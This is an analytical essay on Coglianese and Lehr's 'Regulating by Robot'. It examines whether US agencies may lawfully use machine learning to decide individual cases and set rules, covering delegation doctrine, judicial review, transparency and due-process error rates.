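# "Regulating by Robot": Coglianese and Lehr on Machine Learning in US Agency Decisions

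## What did Coglianese and Lehr ask, and which agency decisions did they have in mind?

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr ask whether US federal agencies may lawfully hand decisions to machine learning, meaning methods that find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. The article appeared in volume 105 of the Georgetown Law Journal. Coglianese was then a professor of law and of political science at the University of Pennsylvania and directed the Penn Program on Regulation. Lehr was a research affiliate of the programme and was about to begin a law degree at Yale. Their question arises because administrative law, which governs agencies, developed on the assumption that human officials make the government's decisions. They concluded that existing constitutional and statutory law allowed agencies to use machine learning, sometimes without an official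 intervening, and they recommended "measured optimism" about doing so.

Coglianese and Lehr were responding to alarm about artificial intelligence. Their opening pages quote Elon Musk, who had called it the "biggest existential threat", and Stephen Hawking, who had warned that it could end the human race. Coglianese had already sketched a more hopeful view in a May 2016 newspaper essay, which The Regulatory Review republished online as *Robot Regulators Could Eliminate Human Error*. The essay recommended "cautious optimism".

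Coglianese and Lehr say in a footnote that they know of no other comprehensive analysis of the constitutional and administrative law questions that machine learning raises for regulatory agencies. The footnote lists partial predecessors, the closest of which is "Cyberdelegation and the Administrative State", a 2016 working paper by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court. In a short essay drawn from that paper, *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), Cuéllar defined cyberdelegation as reliance on computer programs to make government decisions. He worried that people would dispute what a program should maximise, and that automation would bring cybersecurity risks that are hard to quantify. He also thought that some human "biases", such as being swayed more by one person's story than by a table of statistics, may be worth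 keeping because empathy depends on them, and that officials may be unable to give reasons the public can follow. Coglianese and Lehr adopted Cuéllar's term in their discussion of delegation, but they were considerably more hopeful than he was.

### Rules and individual cases

Congress writes statutes and leaves much of the detail to agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* gives agencies' technical expertise as perhaps the most important reason. An agency's rules can bind people just as a statute does, so the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets a default procedure for making them: the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. A court may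 strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step.

Agencies also decide cases. In *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, Harrington and Sheffner (2021) describe adjudication as a legally binding agency decision that settles a claim or dispute involving particular, identified parties. Rulemaking usually governs future conduct and affects broad classes of people who are not individually identified. For example, an agency makes a rule when it regulates how all operators must maintain their pipelines, and it adjudicates when it orders one operator to close one pipeline. Adjudication ranges from trial-like hearings in immigration courts, to Department of Veterans Affairs rulings on benefit claims with no government lawyer opposing the veteran, to the brief interviews through which the State Department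 handles millions of visa applications a year.

Coglianese and Lehr coined terms for two kinds of automation. In "adjudicating by algorithm", an algorithm decides an individual case, such as a licence or a benefit claim. In "rulemaking by robot", which they also call "regulating by robot", an algorithm decides the content of a general rule. *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, their plain summary for an Oxford law blog, describes an algorithm that chooses which of many possible rules the agency will adopt.

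### How machine learning differs from older statistics

The legal argument relies on a technical difference between ordinary regression and machine learning. In ordinary regression, the analyst specifies an equation by choosing the explanatory variables and how they combine, then uses data to estimate how strongly each one is related to the outcome. If the equation matches the real process, the estimates may support a claim about causes. Machine learning, as Coglianese and Lehr present it, requires no such equation in advance. The analyst supplies data and a measurable goal, called the objective function, and the algorithm searches for the combination of inputs that best meets that goal.

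Coglianese and Lehr use handwritten digit recognition as their worked example. The objective function is classification accuracy, meaning how often the program labels a handwritten two as a two. The training images already carry the correct labels, so every error counts against the program. The algorithm passes through the images repeatedly, trying many mathematical descriptions of shapes and keeping those that lower the error rate. It might find that the top of a two tends to be a semicircle facing downward. But the user cannot really tell which features the algorithm uses or how it combines them. They make the same point about random forests, a common method that averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees. An analyst can read a single tree and see roughly how its variables work, but that reveals little about the whole forest.

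The results also do not establish causes. If an algorithm forecasts less crime from older people, it does not follow that growing older makes a person less likely to offend. In exchange, the agency gets forecasts that Coglianese and Lehr consider much more accurate than those from conventional statistics, expert judgement or intuition.

From this account, Coglianese and Lehr draw three properties that together make machine learning legally distinctive. It is self-learning, because no person specifies how each variable enters the prediction. It is a black box, because users cannot explain its outputs in the intuitive or causal terms that agencies ordinarily use to justify their actions. And it is fast and automatic, so an agency can shorten human deliberation or skip it. These properties invite challenges under the law on delegation of power, due process, discrimination and transparency. Coglianese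 and Lehr add that algorithms are "autonomous" only in that they can run continuously and can trigger official action; people still choose the objective function and decide how to use the output. Much of the paper's later argument depends on this qualification.

### What agencies were doing by 2017

The article's list of agency uses of machine learning is now dated, and it was modest even then. One of the earliest federal examples came from the Postal Service. By 1988 its contractors had a method for extracting address images from envelopes, and researchers used the resulting data to develop early programs that read handwritten zip codes.

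ToxCast, the EPA's chemical screening programme, is closer to regulation. Animal testing is slow and costly, and tens of thousands of chemicals were on the market. ToxCast uses automated tests, called assays, that expose living cells or isolated proteins to a chemical and detect biological changes that may indicate toxicity. According to EPA's *Toxicity Forecaster (ToxCast)* (2016), the first phase, completed in 2009, tested over 300 chemicals in more than 500 assays, and the second, completed in 2013, tested over 2,000 in more than 700. Coglianese and Lehr cite an estimate that machine learning in one first-phase application could save the government $980,000 for each toxic chemical correctly identified. The EPA used the predictions to choose chemicals for further testing, not to restrict them.

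ToxCast, however, is an awkward example of a black box. Coglianese and Lehr name linear discriminant analysis as the learning method, and Martin, Knudsen and colleagues describe how they used it in *Predictive Model of Rat Reproductive Toxicity from ToxCast High Throughput Screening* (2011). They tested each assay for a statistical association with reproductive harm in rats, discarded most of the assays, grouped the rest by gene or assay family, and fitted a linear combination of the groups. The model was 76% accurate on 21 chemicals from outside the main training set, and the scientists could name the receptors and enzymes behind its predictions. Because people chose the inputs and the form of the equation, the method is closer, by the article's contrast, to regression than to an algorithm that finds its own patterns.

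The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a better example. In 2001 it began developing a model that used neural networks, among other methods, to predict which small businesses and self-employed taxpayers would fail to pay. That year it also started using support vector machines, another learning technique, to predict abuse and fraud in tax returns and to send cases to human reviewers based on the probability of abuse or fraud and the money at stake. A programme launched in 2009 compared tax filings with credit card and other third-party data. The agency's funding request for enforcement targeting rose from $1.4 million in 2012 to over $39 million in 2016.

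Coglianese and Lehr had one working example of rulemaking by robot, the traffic lights run by the city of Los Angeles. A red light is a rule for anyone who wants to drive down the street at that moment, and in their account a machine-learning system sets it without any official deciding or being able to explain why. Descriptions of the system leave it unclear whether it used machine learning. Popular Science's *In Attempt To Break Gridlock, Los Angeles Becomes First City To Synchronize*, quoting the New York Times story on which Coglianese and Lehr relied, does report software that used past data to predict jams "all without human involvement". But the U.S. Department of Transportation's *In Los Angeles, adaptive signal control systems improved travel time* (2007) describes a simpler system that reads detectors in the road and adjusts the length and division of each signal cycle to match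 demand. LADOT's *Advanced Transportation System and Coordination (ATSAC)* (2018), from the city's transport department, calls the system "adaptive", never mentions machine learning, and notes that staff program special timings for stadium events. All of this is compatible with formulas that engineers wrote, so the example shows automatic rule-setting but is weak evidence that a self-learning black box was already making rules.

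Nobody knew how common such uses were. A 2004 survey by the congressional auditing office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had found 52 of 128 federal agencies engaged in "data mining", but Coglianese and Lehr could not tell how many of those efforts involved machine learning, and they knew of no later count. In another footnote, they judged that natural language software might fill in the factual statements of a rule document but could not compose a nuanced explanation of the rule's background and purposes, a judgement that language models have since made out of date.

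### Where the legal doubt begins

Coglianese and Lehr think most of these uses raise no serious question of administrative law. They explain why with a table that sorts uses by the algorithm's role and the type of agency action. The role is supportive when officials treat the output as one input to their own independent judgement, and determinative when the output settles the matter. The action may be an adjudication, a rulemaking, or something the law commits to the agency's discretion, by which they mean that courts will not review it. Only two of the six combinations raise doubts, those in which an algorithm determines an adjudication or a rule.

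Coglianese and Lehr offer the table as a heuristic and note exceptions. An agency could abuse its discretion by choosing inspection targets in a discriminatory way, and Congress could forbid an agency to use machine learning even as an aid. The table also gives no test for what counts as "independent". If an official signs whatever the model recommends, a nominally supportive use would be determinative in practice.

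Their main example is the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which oversees the country's gas, oil and chemical pipelines with a limited staff of inspectors. They start from a 2008 statistical study, *Data-Driven Risk Models Could Help Target Pipeline Safety Inspections*, in which Kowalewski and Young observed that safety agencies commonly relied on expert judgement to weight risk factors, and sought to derive the weights from data instead. Coglianese and Lehr describe that approach as a regression on a dozen or so variables that analysts had picked beforehand. They then imagine the agency going further, in stages.

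First, a learning algorithm replaces the regression. It uses hundreds of variables, from operators' tax returns to the diversity of their workforces, to rank stretches of pipeline by predicted risk. PHMSA then sends its inspectors to the stretches ranked highest. Nobody can readily say why one stretch outranks another, but Coglianese and Lehr expect little legal resistance because the law already lets the agency decide where to send inspectors. They cite *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court treated decisions not to enforce as generally within an agency's absolute discretion. If an agency may pick sites at random, as some do, it may also pick them by a better method. The same reasoning applies if the agency sends drones instead of inspectors.

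Next, suppose that remote sensors feed the algorithm in real time and it forecasts an imminent failure. An order to shut the line binds a particular operator, so the agency is now adjudicating rather than allocating its own staff. If an official weighs the forecast and decides, the use is still supportive. In the last stage, the system sends the order to the operator's computerised valves and the pipeline closes without human intervention. This is adjudicating by algorithm, which falls in the doubtful part of the table. The forecast may be the same at every stage, but the stages differ in the forecast's legal effect and in whether a person decides to act on it.

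PHMSA was far from doing this in 2017. GAO reported that year that the agency had analysed its model for ranking inspections while developing it in 2012, but had not documented the results or analysed the model since. Coglianese and Lehr's other examples of automated adjudication, pilot licences based on a forecast of each applicant's safety and merger reviews based on predicted prices, were also hypothetical. They thought rulemaking would be even harder to automate, because a rule depends on value choices and on claims about what it will cause, and prediction alone can't provide either.

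### What the authors set aside

The conclusion covers only the civil work of federal agencies. Military, national security and criminal justice uses appear as background, because other scholars had already studied them extensively, and the cities serve only as illustrations. Coglianese and Lehr also leave privacy out of the legal analysis, on the grounds that others had covered it widely, that it is not peculiar to agencies, and that privacy concerns stem more from collecting large data sets than from the algorithms. That is a large omission for a reader who worries mainly about what the government knows about people. They do not claim to settle whether every application is legal, since much depends on how a given agency uses a given method.

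The last part of the article lists reasons an agency might hesitate to use a system that a court would uphold. One is that designers have to express value judgements as numbers. They often have to state how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger, a ratio that officials have rarely had to write down. Coglianese and Lehr ask who should set this ratio and whether the public should have a say. They concede Cuéllar's point that people who agree on a broad goal seldom agree on how to carry it out, and they warn against leaving such choices to junior analysts whom no senior official supervises.

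Agencies must also decide how much error is acceptable. A small gain in accuracy may not justify the cost of the data and staff, and the public may demand a larger gain from a machine than from a person, as it seems to with self-driving cars. People also tend to see government as more legitimate when it treats them with empathy, and they may find it cold to become data points even if the decisions improve. Coglianese and Lehr therefore wanted officials to listen to those affected while designing a system. The executive branch had over 1.8 million full-time employees, and Coglianese and Lehr were unsure how many jobs automation would eliminate. They suggested retraining some of those workers to support the algorithms.

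## Can an agency let an algorithm choose a rule, and explain the result?

Prediction alone cannot determine the content of a rule, so Coglianese and Lehr combine machine learning with simulation. They imagine the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, deciding whether to adopt a new rule and, if so, which version. OSHA would use an agent-based model, a program in which simulated "agents" observe their surroundings and act to reach a goal.

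OSHA's programmers start by listing candidate rules, including "no rule". The model contains agents that represent employers, whose goal might be to maximise profit. OSHA does not know how real employers would respond to each candidate, so a learning algorithm works out the most profitable response for each simulated employer. The model then calculates the consequences, such as the number of injuries. Another agent, representing OSHA, tries the candidates and selects the one whose consequences score best on an objective function that real OSHA officials have written. In symbols, if a(r) is the employers' best response to a rule r and U is the objective function, the program selects the r for which U(r, a(r)) is largest.

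The estimate of a(r) is the weak point because historical data come from a world without the proposed rule. OSHA would often have to simulate data as well, which it can do only if it already understands how workplaces operate. Coglianese and Lehr cite a model of how to move infectious patients around a hospital, where simulation works because the actors are few and researchers know roughly how infection spreads. They doubt that regulators often know as much about complex financial products or advanced industrial plants. They expect people to keep making the most consequential rules. Automation would suit routine rules, or rules that must change very quickly, such as the "circuit breakers" that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply.

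### Who has to supply the goal?

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency make rules only if Congress provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have required very little guidance. The Supreme Court has upheld instructions to act in the "public interest", and 1935 is the only year in which it struck down statutes for lacking an intelligible principle.

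Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning easily passes the "intelligible principle" test for delegations by Congress, because an algorithm cannot run without a precise objective function. They reason that if courts accept "public interest" as a standard, courts must also accept a goal that officials can write as an equation.

The principle, however, has to come from Congress. If Congress expressly authorised rulemaking by algorithm, it might well state the goal, as Coglianese and Lehr presume. But they think an agency is more likely to adopt an algorithm under an ordinary statute, written without algorithms in mind. The agency would then write the objective function itself. A lower court once found the EPA's power to set air quality standards too open-ended and invited the agency to adopt a narrower reading, but the Supreme Court rejected that remedy in *Whitman v. American Trucking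 Associations* (2001). An agency cannot cure an unconstitutional delegation by choosing limits for itself, because in choosing them it would exercise the very power that Congress may not hand over.

The Court still upheld the statute, holding that Congress had given enough guidance by telling the EPA to set standards "requisite to protect the public health". That guidance has to come from the statute, so an objective function written by the agency can't make the delegation constitutional, however precise it is. This rarely threatens Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion in practice, since courts nearly always find the statute adequate, but the conclusion then depends on the courts' leniency rather than on anything about algorithms.

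In *Whitman*, the Court also held that the Clean Air Act barred the EPA from considering costs when it set these standards. An objective function that traded health against compliance costs would therefore be unlawful under that statute, however precise it was. Many economists would write the function that way.

The Supreme Court had a chance to become less lenient about delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned the charges that telecommunications companies pay into a fund for affordable phone and internet service. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to raise what was "sufficient" for the purpose, without setting a rate or a ceiling. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three and refused to require a numerical limit. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) lists the decision as one in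 which the Court declined to revive the nondelegation doctrine. The lenient approach that Coglianese and Lehr took as their premise in 2017 has therefore survived.

### Is the algorithm a private delegate or a thermometer?

Courts are much stricter when Congress gives lawmaking power to private parties. The statute in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) let large coal producers and miners set terms for their competitors, and the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Coglianese and Lehr give three reasons why courts would probably disagree with a critic who said that delegating to a machine is worse, since a machine is further from government than a coal producer is.

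Unlike a coal producer, which gains by hurting its rivals, an algorithm has no self-interest and optimises whatever objective its designers specify. Coglianese and Lehr add the condition that authorised government officials must set that objective. Agencies often lack the staff to do this and hire contractors, who do have interests. A contractor that chooses the training data, or decides which simplifications are acceptable in the simulation, may shape the rule without changing the objective function.

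Their next reason is that people keep ultimate control. Courts allow private bodies to help make rules if the agency can approve, reject or change what they propose. *Consumers' Research* strengthened this point. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's needs each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the charge. The Court found no unlawful private delegation, because the company works under the FCC, which makes the decision. Under FCC rules, the company's figures count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Court evidently accepted approval by silence, at least from officials who had time to object.

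An algorithm that adjusts trading rules from second to second gives officials no time to review each change before it takes effect. Coglianese and Lehr say that people can always reject a machine's rule or "pull the plug", but they concede that this may be impractical at high speed. Officials could then disable or modify the system only after a bad rule had already bound traders. They would therefore have to exercise control mostly beforehand, by deciding which rules the algorithm can choose from, how far it can adjust them, and what conditions trigger an automatic stop. An agency that set those limits loosely and relied on the off switch would have a weak claim to be choosing the rules itself.

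The notice-and-comment procedure also makes it hard for agencies to change rules quickly. In a footnote, Coglianese and Lehr say that re-running an algorithm on new data would require a new rulemaking if the prescription changed, unless the agency had "good cause" to skip the procedure. They think agencies could often claim good cause in fast-moving settings. An agency could instead adopt one rule stating that an algorithm will set the standard continuously. That would probably avoid repeated rulemakings, but they warn that it might fail for lack of reasons and transparency. The public would also have to comment on a procedure without knowing what it will require of anyone.

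The remaining argument is that the algorithm works like a measuring device. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court let the FCC rely on a private company, Arbitron, to measure local radio markets for its ownership rules. The FCC had not improperly delegated its authority, because it remained the "sole arbiter" of whether a combination of stations served the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr compare the simulation to Arbitron's figures and to a thermometer that food-safety officials use to decide how cold to store fish.

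The comparison fits only part of the system. A thermometer measures how cold the fish is, and a person decides how cold it should be. Arbitron reported who listened to which station. The forecast of employers' responses, a(r), is similar, although nobody can check it directly as they can a temperature reading. But the OSHA program also compares the candidate rules and picks one, and in the version that Coglianese and Lehr defend, it "immediately promulgates the resulting rule". They would reply that the pick follows mechanically from goals and options that officials chose. That reply is persuasive when the officials could foresee roughly what the program would pick and why, but less so when they adopted the program because they couldn't foresee this.

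### What an agency head may pass on

Statutes usually give power to a named official, such as "the Secretary" or "the Administrator". Coglianese and Lehr argue that such an official may use an algorithm, just as she may use subordinates, because she can override either and so never hands over her authority completely or irrevocably. When the algorithm acts at high speed, this argument has the same weakness as the one about control.

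Coglianese and Lehr also relied on *Chevron* (1984), under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They found it hard to see how a court could call a decision to use machine learning unreasonable, though they warned that deference might shrink. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If OSHA said that "the Secretary shall determine" allowed a program to select the rule, a court would treat that as a legal question and would not have to defer to OSHA's answer.

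*Loper Bright* did not make automated rulemaking unlawful. The Court recognised that Congress may give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate". Judges then fix the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. The comparison with subordinates never depended on *Chevron*, but an agency whose statute is silent can no longer rely on *Chevron* deference, which was its safest argument. Caputo also describes the renewed "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise major policy choices. An agency that proposed to use an algorithm to run a whole market's rules would invite an objection under that doctrine.

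Caputo reads the Court's recent decisions as moving power to institutions that the justices regard as comprehensible, so that the public can tell who is responsible for what. He includes *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Court overruled the ninety-year-old precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. If he is right, a rule that no official can explain is more likely to be struck down than analyzing each legal doctrine separately would suggest.

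### Reasons that a court would accept

Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court asks whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation for its rule. Under the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a rule fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency can meet this standard by explaining what the algorithm was maximising and showing that it worked, without saying in intuitive terms why the algorithm chose one rule over others.

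In *State Farm*, the government had dropped a requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars, and it lost largely because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agent-based model can choose only from the candidate rules that its programmers entered. If that list omitted an obvious alternative, the agency would repeat the government's mistake no matter how well the algorithm searched, and a challenger could prove it without understanding the algorithm.

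Coglianese and Lehr rely on *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) to support judicial deference. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld nuclear regulators' assumption that long-term storage of radioactive waste would not affect the environment. It said that judges should be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Coglianese and Lehr date the case to a year after *State Farm*, but the Court decided it 18 days earlier, so it was not a retreat from the stricter ruling. The two standards have coexisted from the start, and a judge who distrusts an algorithm can apply *State Farm*.

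*Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) is closer to the problem because it concerned a computer model. A federal appeals court upheld the EPA's use of the model in setting emission standards for coal-fired power stations. The court said that the agency must disclose the model's assumptions and data to the public, and that responsibility for the policy decision must remain "with the agency rather than the computer". Coglianese and Lehr infer that an agency must disclose the objective function, the method for optimising it and the input variables. Disclosure resolves the court's concern about hidden assumptions but does less to resolve its concern about responsibility. For that, an agency would have to show that officials really made the choices that determined the outcome.

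Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires government to explain why. They regard secrecy as an old problem that machine learning does not change much. The black-box nature of machine learning threatens reasoned transparency, but they think the law requires little explanation. An agency would usually need to show that the system has a lawful purpose, that tests confirm it works, and that officials are using it as intended.

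Their main example is *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011). The National Marine Fisheries Service had listed a population of beluga whales as endangered, based partly on a statistical model. The service ran more than ten thousand trials and chose a version of the model that gave a 26 percent risk of extinction within 100 years. Alaska complained that the service had not explained why it chose that version out of 31. The judge sided with the service, noting that Alaska had offered no better method. Coglianese and Lehr point out that the judge relied on peer review and on how well the model fitted the data, and did not ask how the model worked internally.

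But the service could have explained how its model worked. Its scientists had chosen the variables, compared versions of the model with whale counts from 1994 to 2008, and could say what each version assumed. The model also forecast only the risk of extinction, and officials decided how to act on that forecast. The case is therefore good evidence that judges avoid settling technical disputes, but only indirect evidence of how they would treat a system that selects a rule for reasons nobody can state. Coglianese and Lehr also cite the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's finding that the Supreme Court had upheld the agency in over 90 percent of 64 arbitrary-and-capricious cases since 1982. That evidence is indirect too, because human officials made the decisions in those cases. In a footnote, Coglianese and Lehr grant that deference is arguably less suited to automated rulemaking, though they see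 no fundamental obstacle if the agency justifies how it designed and ran the system.

Coglianese and Lehr also expect technical progress to help. Researchers can measure how much worse an algorithm's predictions become without a given variable, and can plot how its output changes as one variable rises. They acknowledge that statisticians had yet to test many of these methods rigorously. Since the methods describe associations, they can't show that an OSHA rule will reduce injuries. That claim would still rest on the assumptions in the simulation.

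### What may stay hidden

The Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records, but it has exemptions. One protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Another covers certain law-enforcement information, including guidelines whose release could help people evade the law. Coglianese and Lehr explain how the law-enforcement exemption could apply to rulemaking. OSHA's simulation might include a model of which employers would break each candidate rule. OSHA could later use that model to choose whom to inspect, so it might withhold the model from the start.

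A contractor might claim its optimisation method as a trade secret. Coglianese and Lehr accept that the public might then learn the "why" of a rule but not fully the "how". This is in tension with their list of what an agency must disclose to survive review under *State Farm*, which includes the optimisation method. Naming the general technique might be enough, but courts have sometimes demanded more. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), an appeals court held that the FCC could not rely on studies while keeping parts of them from the public. An agency may still have to show commenters the basis of a rule even when that material is exempt from records requests.

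Some of this conflict is avoidable. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that agencies write disclosure into their contracts, that outside experts review secret material under confidentiality agreements, or that a judge examine it in private. Evidence from local government in Brauneis and Goodman's *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018) gives them some support. Over-broad claims of trade secrecy were a problem, but the study found that meaningful transparency requires governments to create proper records of a system's objectives and testing, and does not usually require the secret code. Bloch-Wehba (2021), in *Transparency's AI Problem*, is more pessimistic about freedom-of-information law, which depends on someone making a request and works badly for privatised functions. Bloch-Wehba would place disclosure duties directly on the companies that sell AI to government.

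### Does the law reward obscurity?

Even full disclosure helps only people who can use it. Wendy Wagner and Martin Murillo develop this point in the Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* (2021), which concentrates on environmental and public health rules. They worry about the incentives this gives agencies, because a court will normally consider only objections raised during the comment period. If a model is so hard to follow that poorly funded groups give up, the agency receives fewer comments and faces fewer lawsuits. Well-funded companies can still afford to take part, and nothing stops the agency from settling the choice of data or algorithm with them before it publishes a proposal.

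Careful agencies may even be worse off. Wagner and Murillo observe that courts test the reasons for a rule far more than the process by which the agency built its model. If an agency adopts a detailed procedure for building models, it gets little credit for following it, and opponents can use any departure against it. An agency can also avoid most of the risk by not using such tools, since courts generally cannot review a failure to act unless Congress has set a deadline.

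This is a serious challenge to Coglianese and Lehr because it builds on much of their legal analysis. The lenient review that makes algorithmic rules lawful also gives agencies little reason to make them understandable. The evidence is indirect. Studies find that business groups dominate many rulemakings, and Wagner and Murillo cite the political scientist Rachel Potter's work on agencies that draft proposals strategically. But most of this evidence comes from older scientific models, and nobody has shown that an agency chose a machine-learning system because the public could not follow it.

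Wagner and Murillo would reward good practice rather than require it, since each new duty would give opponents something else to sue over. Under their proposal, if an agency showed that it had involved experts and the public in the main choices, a court could overturn its technical analysis only for manifest error.

Caputo proposes something similar for the AI era. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" of each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, which courts would review as part of the record. A "material-model-change trigger" would define when an update amounts to amending the rule and so needs new procedure. Under "deference to audit", judges would defer to an agency because it had audited its system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, not simply because of its expertise.

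The trigger addresses the gap that Coglianese and Lehr left in their footnote about re-running an algorithm. They tied new procedure to a change in what the rule prescribes, which for a constantly adjusting system means either endless rulemaking or a standing exemption. Caputo ties it to a change in the system, so routine adjustments could go ahead, but replacing the model might require public comment. Much would depend on what counts as a "material" change, because new data can alter a rule drastically while the model stays the same, and a trigger based only on changes to the software would not cover that.

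Audits might also cost less than case-by-case review, because one evaluation can cover many decisions. As an example of the present burden, Caputo cites a recent revision of the limit on fine particle pollution, which changed one number but took three years and drew 700,000 comments. Still, somebody has to write the audit standards. If the companies that now dominate comment periods wrote them, the imbalance that Wagner and Murillo describe would move to an earlier stage, which the public is even less likely to follow.

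## Can an algorithm decide individual cases with due process and without unlawful discrimination?

When an agency uses an algorithm to decide an individual case, it may take away a person's licence or monthly payment, for example. The Constitution forbids the government to take liberty or property without due process of law, and property here includes benefits to which a statute entitles someone. Coglianese and Lehr ask whether an agency may use an algorithm to take away such a benefit without first giving the person a hearing before an official. They think the answer depends mainly on how often the algorithm is wrong.

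### From a right to a hearing to a balance

Modern due process law starts with the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a suit by New York City residents who had lost, or were about to lose, their welfare payments. The city let recipients object in writing before the cut-off but offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that this was not enough, because welfare paid for food, housing and medical care, and a person who lost it by mistake might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. Before stopping payments, the city had to give its reasons and let recipients speak to the decision-maker in person and confront adverse witnesses.

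Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court let the Social Security Administration end disability benefits after a paper review and offer a hearing later. The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of more procedure, and the government's interest, including cost, in a test lawyers now call Mathews balancing. Disability benefits were not based on financial need, and eligibility depended mostly on medical reports, which people can present well in writing.

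Coglianese and Lehr treat the private interest as fixed, since a benefit is worth the same to its recipient whether a person or an algorithm decides the case. They think the government's interest favours automation, because an agency running a very large programme could save a great deal by skipping advance hearings. The remaining factor, the risk of error, is therefore likely to decide most cases. They concede that *Goldberg* might still rule out machine learning for state welfare benefits.

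The point about savings is weaker than it looks, because an agency with human caseworkers would save the same money by skipping the hearing. An algorithm that made first decisions cheaply might even leave more money for hearings.

### How much error will courts accept?

Coglianese and Lehr collect the error rates that judges have mentioned when applying the test. Courts accepted 3.3% in *Mathews* and 4.4% in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2009), a case about EPA clean-up orders, but found 50%, 51.6% and 74.6% too high. Judges have described the rates in between inconsistently. A court called 18.96% "slight", while dissenting judges called 11.67% "high" and 30% "very high".

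Coglianese and Lehr infer from these cases that a reversal rate under 5% should be low enough to avoid an advance hearing, and add that courts would presumably accept an algorithm with an error rate under 5%. They think this comparison may make an algorithm look worse than it is, because a reversal rate leaves out mistakes that nobody appeals, while an algorithm's error rate includes all its wrong answers on test data.

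It can also make an algorithm look much better than it is, because the two rates are shares of different things. In footnote 29 of *Mathews*, the Supreme Court started with the share of all benefit denials that officials later reversed, which was 12.2%. Leaving out the roughly three-quarters of reversals made at an early stage called reconsideration lowered the figure to 3.3%. That is a share of denials, not of everyone receiving benefits. The Court also called such figures "certainly not controlling". Coglianese and Lehr connect the 3.3% to the Court's remark that a hearing would be worth "substantially less" than in *Goldberg*, but the Court made that remark about medical evidence, before it turned to the statistics.

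An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. An agency pays benefits to 10,000 people, of whom 500 are ineligible. Its algorithm flags 450 of the 500, along with 300 eligible people, and the agency ends benefits for everyone flagged.

| | Terminated | Kept | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ineligible | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Eligible | 300 | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| Total | 750 | 9,250 | 10,000 |

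The algorithm makes 350 mistakes about 10,000 people, an error rate of 3.5%. Yet 300 of the 750 terminations, or 40%, are wrong. If 30 of those 300 people appeal and win, the reversal rate is 30 out of 750, or 4%. Coglianese and Lehr would look at the error rate and the reversal rate, which are both under 5%.

An advance hearing would go only to the 750 people the algorithm flagged, and it could keep 300 of them from wrongly losing benefits. The value of a hearing therefore depends on the 40% figure. The overall error rate is low mainly because most recipients are eligible and are not flagged. Even an agency that never terminated anyone's benefits would have an error rate of just 5%. The agency using the algorithm could answer that an eligible person's chance of losing benefits is only about 3.2% (300 out of 9,500). That is a fair measure of the whole programme, but it is of little use to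 someone who has just received a termination letter.

Coglianese and Lehr could avoid this problem by using the "confusion tables" they mention, which list each type of error separately, as the table above does. They also warn that an agency can trade one type of error for the other by changing the relative weight it gives them. A court that wanted to use error rates would need both the table and the relative weights, rather than a single percentage.

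### Can anyone question the machine?

Coglianese and Lehr suggest that the more substantial due process problem may be how someone can contest a single decision, such as the loss of a benefit, when an error rate describes thousands of decisions. Nobody can readily tell why a learning algorithm made a particular prediction, so the person may not know what evidence to dispute. Sometimes there is no direct evidence. If an agency closes a pipeline because an algorithm forecasts a failure, inspecting the pipe may not prove the forecast wrong, and the operator has to challenge the algorithm itself.

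Few claimants could do that, and Coglianese and Lehr accept that most lawyers and hearing examiners couldn't either. They propose that neutral statistical experts oversee such systems or, more likely, that the agency settle the design beforehand in a rulemaking, with an expert committee or peer review. They also suggest a delay between the prediction and the loss of the benefit, so that people can ask for a hearing. During a pilot phase, those hearings would show how often the algorithm's decisions are reversed, compared with its error rate in testing.

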